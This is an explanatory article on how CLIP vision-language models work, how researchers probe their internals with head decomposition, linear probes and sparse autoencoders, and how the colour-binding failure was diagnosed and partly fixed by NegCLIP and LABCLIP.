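# Probing CLIP to find and fix failures in vision-language models

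## How CLIP works and how its internals are examined

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that place images and captions in one shared space, so a program can measure how well a caption fits a picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and released the trained models' weights. Developers have since used CLIP to classify and segment images, guide image generators, and supply the visual part of larger models that answer questions about pictures.

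CLIP also makes consistent kinds of errors. It attaches colours to the wrong objects, labels objects by the words written on them, relies too much on backgrounds and mishandles negation. Because its weights are public, researchers can look inside the model for the cause of a failure, and in several cases what they found has suggested a fix. Understanding those cases requires some knowledge of how CLIP compares an image with a caption and of the few tools researchers use to examine its internals.

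### Two encoders and one loss

CLIP consists of two separate networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. These vectors are called embeddings. To compare an image embedding $x$ with a text embedding $y$, CLIP uses their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

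which depends only on the angle between them: it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The two encoders exchange no information before this last step. Anything that is to affect the comparison must already be in the two lists of numbers, in a form that a dot product picks up.

For training, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and fed them to the model in batches of $N = 32{,}768$. A batch allows $N^2$ pairings of an image with a caption, and only $N$ of them are real. Writing $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, the contrastive loss is

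$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss falls as matching images and captions become more similar to each other than to the rest of the batch. The learned temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities, and the training code caps the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100.

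The team chose this loss because it made training more efficient. They first trained a model to write out each caption word by word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words the caption contained, in no order. Replacing prediction with matching made learning another four times as efficient. However, matching only trains the encoders to separate the right caption from the other 32,767 in the batch, and a batch of random web captions will seldom contain both "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere". The loss therefore does little to train the encoders to tell those two apart.

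### Classification without training examples

A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes without labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the predicted class is the one whose caption embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding.

Suppose a picture of a dog has cosine similarity 0.27 with "A photo of a dog", 0.24 with "A photo of a wolf" and 0.19 with "A photo of a cat". CLIP multiplies these by 100 to get 27, 24 and 19. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities by raising $e$ to each number and dividing each result by the total, which gives about 95 per cent for dog, 5 per cent for wolf and 0.03 per cent for cat. Because a similarity gap of only 0.03 separates 95 per cent from 5 per cent, a fairly small unwanted contribution to the embedding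 can reverse a decision.

The best of the 2021 models reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. Writing the captions with the template "A photo of a" instead of using bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates raised it by a further 3.5.

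Radford and colleagues also point out that a zero-shot classifier is a linear classifier. Each class has a vector of weights, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the image's embedding. The text encoder produces these weights from a caption, whereas a linear classifier's weights are usually fitted to training examples.

### The contrastive encoders of 2026

The original CLIP is old, but its design is still widely used. In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) list OpenCLIP, SigLIP, Perception Encoder, EVA and MetaCLIP as its more recent relatives. Their own encoder family, from Google DeepMind, is trained with three losses, including CLIP's. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) extends a single encoder of this kind from images to video and audio.

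SigLIP 2, also from Google DeepMind, is among the most common choices. The original SigLIP replaced CLIP's loss, in which captions compete with each other, with a separate yes-or-no classification of whether each image and caption in the batch belong together. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) kept that loss and added training on captioning, locating objects and filling in masked parts of the image. At the same network size and image resolution (ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels), SigLIP 2 reaches 78.2 per cent zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.3 per cent for the original CLIP.

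Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that most models that answer questions about images still use a pretrained encoder, and that SigLIP 2 is a common choice. However, Kimi K3 trains its vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, and some recent systems have no separate encoder. When Brown and colleagues held data and total computation equal, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. A diagnosis of CLIP applies most directly to systems with a CLIP-style encoder, which could become a smaller share of new systems.

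### The image embedding as a sum

Most research on CLIP's internals studies versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer. This encoder cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a patch token. It also adds a class token, a vector that gathers a summary of the whole image. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens through several parallel units called attention heads, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately.

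Neither part overwrites what is there. Each computes something and adds it on. With $Z^{l}$ for the tokens after layer $l$,

$$\hat Z^{l}=Z^{l-1}+\mathrm{Attn}^{l}(Z^{l-1}),\qquad Z^{l}=\hat Z^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l}).$$

The final image embedding is the class token after the last layer, multiplied by a matrix $P$ that carries it into the space shared with text. Since the class token is a running sum and $P$ is linear, the embedding is a sum as well. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to split it into one contribution per head:

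$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=Pz^{0}_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c^{\,l,h}+\sum_{l}P\,\bigl[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}\bigr]_{\text{cls}},\qquad c^{\,l,h}=P\sum_{i}\alpha^{l,h}_{i}\,W^{l,h}z^{\,l-1}_{i}.$$

Here $z^{0}_{\text{cls}}$ is the initial class token, and $c^{\,l,h}$ is what head $h$ of layer $l$ adds to the embedding. The number $\alpha^{l,h}_i$ is the head's attention weight from the class token to position $i$ (the weights sum to 1), and the matrix $W^{l,h}$ determines what the head copies from that position. Real CLIP models also rescale the class token just before $P$. The decomposition takes the scale from the model's run on that image, folds it into $P$, and divides the leftover constant equally among the terms.

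Gandelsman and colleagues used ablation to find out which terms matter. Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. Zero-ablation sets the contribution to zero. Mean-ablation sets it to its average over many images, which removes only what the component adds about the specific image. If accuracy drops, the model depended on the component, whereas a rise means the component was hurting accuracy. A good experiment also removes an equal number of random components for comparison, because removing almost any component changes accuracy a little.

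Mean-ablating the direct contributions of all MLPs in a ViT-L/14 model lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25 to 74.12 per cent. Mean-ablating the attention layers had little effect until the last four. Nearly all of the direct contribution therefore comes from the 64 heads in those four layers, few enough to examine one at a time. The experiment changes what a component adds to the final sum but not what later layers receive from it, so an early layer can be essential and still show almost no direct effect.

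### Putting words to the heads

Each head's contribution lies in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so a researcher can compare it with a caption just as CLIP compares a whole image. For a caption $t$, the dot product $\langle M_{\text{text}}(t),\,c^{\,l,h}\rangle$ is the amount by which the head raises or lowers that caption's score. The sum of these amounts over all heads, plus the smaller terms, is the full dot product between the caption and image embeddings. Cosine similarity divides this total by the length of the image embedding, which is the same for every caption and so does not affect which caption scores highest.

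A single dot product describes one head on one image. To characterise a head in general, Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm called TextSpan:

1. Record the head's contribution for a large set of images.
2. Take a pool of short descriptions (they used 3,498, mostly general ones that ChatGPT had written) and embed each with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Pick the description whose dot product with the head's contributions varies most from image to image.
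4. Subtract that direction from the contributions and from the remaining descriptions, and pick again.

The result is a ranked list of phrases that account for most of the variation in the head's output. For one head in layer 22 of ViT-L/14, the list begins with "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads yield lists of colours, animals, letters or places where the photograph might have been taken. To check that these lists capture what CLIP uses, the team kept only the part of each late head's contribution that lay along its 60 chosen descriptions and replaced the rest of the network's direct contributions with their means. Accuracy on ImageNet was still 72.77 per cent.

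Labeling heads is less clear-cut than these examples suggest. TextSpan can return only phrases that are in the pool, and someone must then decide what the phrases for each head have in common. Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, ran TextSpan on six CLIP models and measured the share of heads for which at least three descriptions fit the label. It ranged from 14.5% in one of the smaller models to 56.2% in one of the two large models. So even in the best case, many of the late heads had no single clear role.

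The method also does not work unchanged on every successor to CLIP. SigLIP 2 forms its embedding with an extra attention step over all the tokens, so a formula built around the class token must be reworked before it applies. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) reports a related difficulty with another technique that reads intermediate image tokens through CLIP's text space. The signal that technique relies on was about five times weaker in a SigLIP model than in a large CLIP model, which the paper attributes to the different loss.

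Unlike the head decomposition, which divides up only the image, the method in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) divides up both the image and the caption. It takes the similarity score, subtracts the part that remains when a black image or an empty caption replaces the real one, and distributes the difference over pairs of one caption word and one image patch. This can show, for instance, whether the word "dog" affects the score through the patches showing the dog or those showing its lead. In the paper's tests, CLIP models matched words with the right image regions, but much better for some kinds of object than for others.

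### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Text comparison works only for properties that a caption can express and that CLIP's text encoder represents properly. A linear probe has neither limitation. It is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's representations, to test whether some property can be read from them. For a representation $h$, the probe computes

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

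and training chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p_{y_k}(h_k)+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

over $n$ labelled examples, where $y_k$ is the correct label of example $k$. The second term discourages large weights and so limits overfitting.

Radford and colleagues' procedure is still a fair template. They froze the encoder, extracted a vector for every image, and fitted the probe with values of $\lambda$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{6}$. They chose the best value on validation data, refitted the probe on the training and validation data together, and reported accuracy on held-out test images. Judging that accuracy requires a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label or of the same probe on another model's representations.

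A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen and trains only a simple classifier, because retraining the whole network on the new task can teach it what pretraining missed and so hide the failure. The probe can do little to make up for those gaps. It also has the same mathematical form as CLIP's zero-shot classifier, so comparing the two shows how much accuracy is lost when captions supply the weights. On most of the 27 datasets in the 2021 study, zero-shot accuracy was 10 to 25 percentage points below the probe's.

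High probe accuracy does not guarantee that another system can use the encoder. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) connected 70 vision encoders to each of three small language models. The correlation between the encoders' ranking by linear probe and their ranking inside the combined models was only 0.48 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement.

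A probe needs labels, and so finds only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network that takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and rewrites it as a few active entries in a long list $f$, often many times longer than $x$ itself:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1.$$

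ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss makes the reconstruction $\hat x$ resemble the original. The second penalises the total activity in $f$, so that most entries are zero for any one image; some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the corresponding column of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. A researcher names a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, and can then set it to zero, rebuild $\hat x$, and see how CLIP's output changes. The reconstruction is never perfect, and the analysis misses whatever it leaves out.

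### Three causes of failure

CLIP can produce the same wrong label for three different reasons, which can't be told apart from the label alone. The embedding may lack the information needed for the right answer. It may contain that information in a form that cosine similarity with a caption does not use. Or the similarity may use the information, but an unwanted signal outweighs it.

Radford and colleagues' scores for ViT-L/14 illustrate the difference between missing and unused information. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs in ten classes of land use, zero-shot accuracy was 59.9 per cent and a linear probe reached 98.2. The encoder had captured nearly all the information the task required, but classification with captions did not make full use of it. On a test of counting objects in synthetic scenes, zero-shot accuracy was 24.3 per cent and the probe reached 57.8. The encoder had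 captured some information about number, but a large part was either absent or not recoverable by a linear classifier. The small training set for the counting probe, only 2,000 images, complicates the comparison. Both probes also read the vector just before the matrix $P$, so some of the gap may come from what $P$ discards rather than from the captions.

The third cause shows up in the head decomposition. Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, score each head by how far it favours one class caption over another:

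$$V^{l,h}=\langle M_{\text{text}}(t_1),c^{\,l,h}\rangle-\langle M_{\text{text}}(t_2),c^{\,l,h}\rangle.$$

Suppose CLIP is given a photo of a heron in a wood, with "waterbird" as $t_1$ and "landbird" as $t_2$. If the heads that respond to the bird's shape add 0.03 and the heads that respond to the trees add −0.05, the total is −0.02 and CLIP answers "landbird", even though its representation still contains the information about the heron. Removing the second group of heads leaves 0.03, so CLIP answers "waterbird". This is roughly how Gandelsman and colleagues reduced CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

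| Cause | Typical evidence | Repair that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Information is missing | Even a well-trained probe does poorly | Retrain the encoder, or use another one |
| Information is present but unused | A probe does well where captions do badly | Keep the encoder and learn a new way to read it |
| An unwanted signal outweighs it | Accuracy rises when a component is removed | Remove or weaken that component |

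Misdiagnosing a failure in CLIP leads to the wrong repair. A new classifier can't recover information that the encoder discarded, and if only a few attention heads cause the failure, disabling them takes much less compute than retraining the whole encoder.

In practice, these categories overlap. A probe can learn weights that cancel out a background, so it may score well whether the useful signal was unused or outweighed by another. Ablation is a better test for telling these cases apart, because removing a competing signal helps only if there was one. A poor probe score is also ambiguous. The embedding may contain the property in a form that no linear classifier can read, or the property may be in the patch tokens but never reach the class token. The fault may also lie in the text encoder. If it gives "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" almost the same embedding,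 no change to the image encoder will separate them.

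## Colours attached to the wrong objects

When a picture contains more than one object, CLIP often attaches a colour to the wrong one. Given an image of a red cube and a blue sphere, it scores "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" almost equally. Here it lacks binding, the ability to represent which attribute belongs to which object. Without it, a model behaves like a bag of words, representing red, blue, cube and sphere but not which colour goes with which shape.

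Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh measured this failure in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), using three sets of computer-generated scenes with two objects each. CLIP had to choose between the correct caption and the same caption with the attributes swapped, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. CLIP was right 56 per cent of the time on CLEVR, a set of coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, 51 per cent on PUG:SPAR, which shows pairs of animals, and 50 per cent on PUG:SPARE, a larger set of animal scenes that the team made.

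Scores this low could mean that the embeddings don't encode which colour belongs to which object, or that they do but the information isn't used. Before this study, researchers had mostly tested images and captions together, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Earlier tests and a repair by retraining

Lewis, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, tested whether CLIP could pick out, for example, a red cube from a picture of several shapes, and found evidence that it does not bind features reliably. Koishigarina and colleagues object to tests of this kind, in which each caption describes only one object. If the picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong caption "a yellow cube" includes a feature of each object, while the correct caption "a yellow sphere" leaves out the cube. A model trained to find the caption that best covers a picture may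 therefore favour the wrong one. Comparing a full description of the picture with a copy in which the colours are swapped avoids this problem.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) used full descriptions of real photographs in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. Their benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), has more than 50,000 test cases. The attribution part pairs a photograph with a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and a wrong one with the two adjectives swapped. CLIP chose the correct caption in 62 per cent of cases. The relation part swaps the two objects in a phrase such as "the horse is eating the grass". In two further parts, the model must pick the correct caption over four scrambled versions of it.

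The Stanford team blamed CLIP's training, in which a model can usually find the right caption without binding attributes to objects. To show this, they scrambled the nouns and adjectives in every caption of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and had CLIP match photographs to captions again. It ranked a correct caption first for 42 per cent of the photographs, down from 50 per cent with intact captions. The eight-point drop is not trivial, but CLIP kept most of its score even though the scrambling removed nearly all information about which attributes belonged to which objects.

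NegCLIP is meant to fix this by adding difficult examples that CLIP's original training lacked. It continues training all of CLIP's weights on COCO and adds a hard negative for each caption, which is a wrong caption made by swapping two nouns, adjectives or phrases in the right one. Each batch also includes photographs that closely resemble one another. Accuracy rose from 62 to 71 per cent on the attribution test and from 46 to 86 per cent on the COCO version of the five-caption test.

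NegCLIP changes about 151 million parameters, so anyone who has stored embeddings from the original model must compute them again. This extra work makes sense if the original encoders discard the information about which colour belongs to which object.

### Reading the colour of one object

To test whether the embeddings record which colour belongs to which object, Koishigarina and colleagues trained separate linear probes on the image and text embeddings, with both encoders frozen. Each probe predicts the colour of one kind of object. The cube probe, for example, predicts the cube's colour from the embedding of a scene that contains a cube. If the embedding recorded only which colours were in the scene, the probe could only pick one of them at chance.

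The team split each dataset by the combination of both objects. CLEVR has 192 combinations of two different shapes in eight colours, and 19 of them appear only in the test set. A probe might be trained on "brown cube and blue sphere" and tested on "brown cube and red cylinder". Because the training data already includes brown cubes, the experiment tests whether a probe can read a familiar pairing of colour and shape in an unfamiliar scene, not whether it can read an entirely new pairing.

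The image probes predicted the right colour or texture 96 per cent of the time on CLEVR test scenes, 99 per cent on PUG:SPAR and 95 per cent on PUG:SPARE. The text probes scored 99 to 100 per cent. These figures are for ViT-L/14, the largest model in the study. With two smaller CLIP models, the image probes scored 90 to 98 per cent.

PUG:SPAR is the weakest of the three tests. Its left-hand animal is always blue or grass-textured and its right-hand animal is always red or stone-textured, so a probe can predict the answer from an animal's position. The team built PUG:SPARE to remove this shortcut. It combines 12 animals and eight colours with every left-right order, four backgrounds and three arrangements in depth.

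The paper compares the probes with a random baseline of 12 per cent, the rate of guessing among eight colours. A stricter comparison is an embedding that lists the scene's colours perfectly but binds none of them. On CLEVR, the two objects have different colours in seven-eighths of the combinations, and there the probe would be right half the time. In the remaining eighth both have the same colour, so it would always be right:

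$$\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 1\approx 0.56.$$

The image probes' 96 per cent is well above this as well.

Koishigarina and colleagues also built such a bag-of-words model as a control. They reset CLIP's encoders to random weights and trained them to detect which colours a scene or caption contained, without linking any colour to an object. Probes on this model identified the right colour 66 per cent of the time from images and 85 per cent from text. Both figures are lower than CLIP's, which supports the claim that CLIP's embeddings contain more than a list of concepts.

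But both figures also exceed 56 per cent, so the control is not a pure bag of words. Training a network to report colours does not force it to erase everything else, and an encoder that processes words in sequence can easily retain some trace of which words were next to each other. The text result is therefore less striking than the image result, because a network whose training did not require it to bind colours to objects still reached 85 per cent. For images, the real model leads the control by 30 points.

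### Crowded scenes

Two-object scenes are the easiest case, so the team repeated the CLEVR experiment with up to ten objects. When several objects shared the target shape, a probe was correct only if it identified all of their colours. Text probes stayed above 80 per cent accuracy at every scene size, while image probes fell from roughly 90 per cent with two objects to about 60 per cent in the fullest scenes. The difference may arise because objects in a picture overlap, whereas a caption gives each object its own words.

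A further experiment borrowed a task from the psychology of vision called conjunctive search. The image contains many green spheres and red cubes, and the question is whether it also contains one red sphere. Neither redness nor roundness gives the target away, since both are everywhere in the picture; only the combination is unique. The team trained a separate linear classifier for each number of objects from 5 to 50, using 800 images for training and 100 for testing. Accuracy stayed above 80 per cent for up to 35 objects, both with these shapes and with coloured letters. Zero-shot classification with captions stayed at chance, and so did a classifier on an untrained CLIP model. (Other researchers had earlier found that LLaVA-1.5, a generative model that sees through CLIP, did poorly on the same task.)

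Counting is an unlikely explanation for these results, although a model could in principle pass the test that way. In a scene of $n$ green spheres and red cubes, every object is either red or a sphere, and none is both, so the number of red objects plus the number of spheres is $n$. Replacing one object with a red sphere raises the total to $n+1$. If an embedding recorded exact counts of colours and shapes, a linear classifier could detect the target without any binding. But the counts would have to be accurate to within one among 35 objects, and Radford and colleagues found in their counting test that even a linear probe recovers number poorly from CLIP's embeddings.

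### How two good embeddings can fail to match

Both embeddings contain the binding, but their cosine similarity does not reflect it. A small example with three numbers per embedding shows how this can happen.

Let the first number stand for the contents of the scene: a cube, a sphere, something red and something blue. Suppose the image encoder uses the second number for binding, with +1 for a red cube and blue sphere and −1 for the reverse. Suppose the text encoder uses the third number for the same purpose. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere, its right caption and the swapped caption are then

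$$x=(1,1,0),\qquad t=(1,0,1),\qquad t^-=(1,0,-1).$$

A probe on images can read the binding from the second number, and a probe on captions can read it from the third. But CLIP compares image and caption number by number, and only the first one overlaps. Each vector has length $\sqrt2$ and both dot products are 1, so

$$\cos(x,t)=\cos(x,t^-)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=0.5.$$

Now multiply the caption embeddings by a matrix that keeps the first number and moves the third into second place:

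$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad At=(1,1,0),\qquad At^-=(1,-1,0).$$

The correct caption's embedding now coincides with the image's, so their cosine similarity is 1, while the swapped caption's similarity to the image is 0. The matrix lets the comparison use binding information that was already in the embeddings.

The probes give some reason to expect that a matrix like this exists for real embeddings. Let $W_o x$ be the scores that the image probe for object $o$ gives to the eight colours, and $V_o t$ the scores of the text probe. When both probes favour the same colour, the dot product of these two lists tends to be large. Adding up this agreement over all objects gives

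$$\sum_o (W_o x)\cdot(V_o t)=x^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_o W_o^{\top}V_o\Bigr)t,$$

which is an ordinary dot product between $x$ and a caption embedding that a single matrix has transformed. Probe scores are noisy, and a probe gives meaningless answers about objects that are absent, so this sum is unlikely to be the best matrix. Training can look for a better one.

### LABCLIP

Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a matrix and called the method LABCLIP (Linear Attribute Binding CLIP). It replaces the dot product $x^{\top}t$ with

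$$s(x,t)=x^{\top}At.$$

The matrix $A$ starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and both encoders stay frozen. Training uses CLIP's own loss, with a permuted caption $t_j^-$ added for every true caption $t_j$. For a batch of $B$ images, the image-to-text part becomes

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\bigl(e^{s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}+e^{s(x_i,t_j^-)/\tau}\bigr)}.$$

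The loss falls when the true caption outscores both the other captions in the batch and the permuted ones. The permuted captions for the synthetic scenes swap the attributes. COCO's captions do not follow a fixed pattern, so their permuted versions use NegCLIP's method of shuffling nouns and adjectives.

On the test scenes, LABCLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 95 per cent of the time for CLEVR, 97 per cent for PUG:SPAR and 94 per cent for PUG:SPARE. Unmodified CLIP scored 58, 53 and 50 per cent. In a harder test, which involved finding the right caption among all those in the dataset, CLIP succeeded 6 per cent of the time on PUG:SPARE and LABCLIP 90 per cent. Retraining both encoders reached 97 to 100 per cent on this harder test across the three datasets, but required adjusting 428 million parameters instead of LABCLIP's 590,000.

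The team then checked whether $A$ aligns the image and text probes on real embeddings, as it does in the three-number example. There, the image probe points along the second axis and the text probe along the third, so the cosine similarity between their weights is 0 before the transformation and 1 after it. With the real embeddings, the similarity before the transformation was 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE. After the team transformed the text embeddings with $A$ and trained new text probes, it rose to 0.75, 0.78 and 0.65.

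Koishigarina and colleagues tested on photographs using ARO and SugarCrepe, a benchmark in which the wrong caption adds a detail to the right one, replaces a detail or swaps two. The figures below are percentages for the ViT-B/32 model. NegCLIP and the main version of LABCLIP were trained on COCO with shuffled captions, and the last column shows a version of LABCLIP trained without shuffled captions.

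| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | LABCLIP | LABCLIP, no shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO attribution | 63 | 71 | 69 | 64 |
| ARO relation | 63 | 81 | 82 | 59 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 60 | 91 | 84 | 42 |
| ARO order, COCO | 48 | 86 | 81 | 32 |
| SugarCrepe, add | 73 | 87 | 81 | 83 |
| SugarCrepe, replace | 80 | 85 | 82 | 83 |
| SugarCrepe, swap | 62 | 75 | 74 | 69 |
| Finding the COCO photograph for a caption | 30 | 41 | 41 | 41 |

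Random guessing scores 20 per cent on the two order tests and 50 per cent on the other ARO and SugarCrepe tests. LABCLIP, with 262,000 trainable parameters, comes close to NegCLIP on most tests. SugarCrepe takes its photographs from COCO, so some of the gain could come from training on similar images. But a LABCLIP matrix trained on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, also improved on CLIP, scoring 68 per cent on both ARO attribution and SugarCrepe's swaps.

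Training the matrix on CLEVR was more than 100 times faster than training NegCLIP. The matrix acts only on captions, so a company with millions of stored image embeddings can keep using them.

The matrix also makes single-object classification worse, and the paper's phrase "slightly worse" understates the drop. The matrix trained on COCO lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 56 to 46 per cent. With CC3M the figure was 51, and with NegCLIP it was 53. A user can avoid the loss by leaving out the matrix for ordinary classification, since the original embeddings are still there. Better binding of attributes also doesn't help with spatial relations such as "left of" and "under". On What'sUp, which tests these, LABCLIP scored 31 per cent, the same as CLIP, and rose to 54 only after training on spatial examples.

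### Binding, or an ear for odd captions?

Shuffled captions often sound wrong. In one of the paper's COCO examples, a caption about a man on a moped becomes one that begins "a dirt with a small road on a red moped". A system could learn to give such text low scores without using the image, and it would then do better on any test whose wrong captions are equally strange.

A single matrix is capable of this. Write each image embedding as $x=m+d$, where $m$ is the average over all images and $d$ is what distinguishes this one. Then

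$$x^{\top}At=m^{\top}At+d^{\top}At.$$

The first term depends only on the caption, so it is the same for every image. Training can turn it into a penalty for odd wording. Only the second term can represent binding, because binding depends on the image.

This shortcut does not work on the synthetic scenes. "A blue cube and a red sphere" is the wrong caption for one CLEVR image and the right one for another, and it sounds as natural as the version with the colours swapped. A score that ignores the image would be right about half the time, far below LABCLIP's 94 to 97 per cent. LABCLIP does nearly as well without any swapped captions in training, scoring 95 per cent on CLEVR, 97 on PUG:SPAR and 90 on PUG:SPARE. These datasets have so few possible scenes that ordinary batches often contain the swapped caption anyway, as the true description of another scene. The conclusion therefore holds for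 rendered scenes that both the image and text embeddings already encoded which colour belonged to which object, and a linear map was enough to connect them.

The ARO results are much weaker evidence. Trained without shuffled captions, LABCLIP scores 64 per cent on attribution, about the same as CLIP, and does worse than CLIP on the other three parts. Almost all of its gain on ARO depends on training with shuffled captions, and ARO's wrong captions are made by similar shuffling.

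In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed how serious this problem is by giving the captions from existing benchmarks to Vera, a language model that judges how plausible a statement is without seeing an image. Vera picked the right caption in 82.6 per cent of ARO's attribution cases, because the wrong captions often describe implausible things, such as an open cat. None of the 17 CLIP models they tested exceeded 64 per cent. NegCLIP's 71 per cent and LABCLIP's 69 per cent are also below Vera's score.

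*The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) offers evidence for the same conclusion. On the ARO relation cases where the more plausible wording is wrong, NegCLIP did worse than both the original CLIP and a version fine-tuned without hard negatives.

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to try to remove the shortcut. They had ChatGPT write fluent wrong captions, checked by hand that each misdescribed its photograph, and then discarded examples until neither Vera nor a grammar checker could beat guessing. On the swap examples, which come closest to the colour problem, the released NegCLIP scored 75.3 per cent and the original CLIP 63.3. Fine-tuning CLIP on COCO without hard negatives reached 70.8, so hard negatives contributed about 4.5 points of NegCLIP's 12-point gain.

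LABCLIP shows almost the same pattern. CLIP scores 62 per cent, the matrix trained without shuffled captions scores 69, and the matrix trained with them scores 74. The five-point gain is the best evidence that training with shuffled captions taught the matrix some binding on real photographs, but it closes only a small fraction of the gap to human performance, which is above 99 per cent.

Altering a caption without making it wrong is another way to test whether a model binds attributes to the right objects or just scores altered text lower. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) rewrites "the crouched cat and the open door" as "the open door and the crouched cat" and calls such captions hard positives. A model passes only if it ranks both correct versions above "the open cat and the crouched door". Ranking the three captions at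 random would pass a third of the time.

NegCLIP fell from 70.9 per cent on the usual test to 56.7 per cent on this one, while CLIP fell from 60.5 to 49.6. NegCLIP was also less consistent than CLIP. It ranked one correct caption above the wrong one and the other below it in 26.4 per cent of cases, compared with 21.7 per cent for CLIP. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to NegCLIP's training data, in which every altered caption is wrong, so the model can lower its loss just by learning to detect alterations. NegCLIP still scored seven points higher than CLIP on the stricter test, so it learned more than how to detect alterations.

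In Kamath and colleagues' comparison, adding hard positives to the training data helped a little, raising the stricter swap score from 60.5 to 61.1 per cent and cutting the erratic cases from 25.1 to 22.9 per cent. Koishigarina and colleagues do not report how LABCLIP does on hard positives. LABCLIP trains on the same kind of shuffled caption as NegCLIP, so it may well have the same weakness, which would be easy to test.

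The claim that CLIP already has the binding information is plausible but unproven for photographs in general. The probes covered only rendered scenes, because photographs lack the systematic labels needed for one probe per object. The best argument for extending the claim to photographs is that NegCLIP, which retrains all of CLIP, beats LABCLIP by only one or two points on ARO attribution and SugarCrepe's swaps. NegCLIP should have a larger lead if CLIP's frozen embeddings lacked something that this kind of training could restore.

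Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, also attribute much of the problem to how image and caption embeddings are compared. They left the encoders unchanged, matched regions of the image with segments of the caption instead of comparing two whole embeddings, and report a large improvement. But matching part by part itself supplies some of the binding, so the result is weaker evidence about what a single embedding of a whole scene contains.

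Even on rendered scenes, LABCLIP's matrix does not generalise to colour-object pairings missing from its training data. Lewis and colleagues built a two-object dataset in which certain pairings, such as brown cubes, never appear in training. On the missing pairings, LABCLIP was right 1.29 per cent of the time, and Lewis and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP was right 0.25 per cent of the time. When Koishigarina and colleagues redivided the same data so that every pairing appeared in training, LABCLIP reached 94.3 per cent. The failure on new pairings has to do with how each encoder stores them.

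## Why readable binding information does not match across images and text

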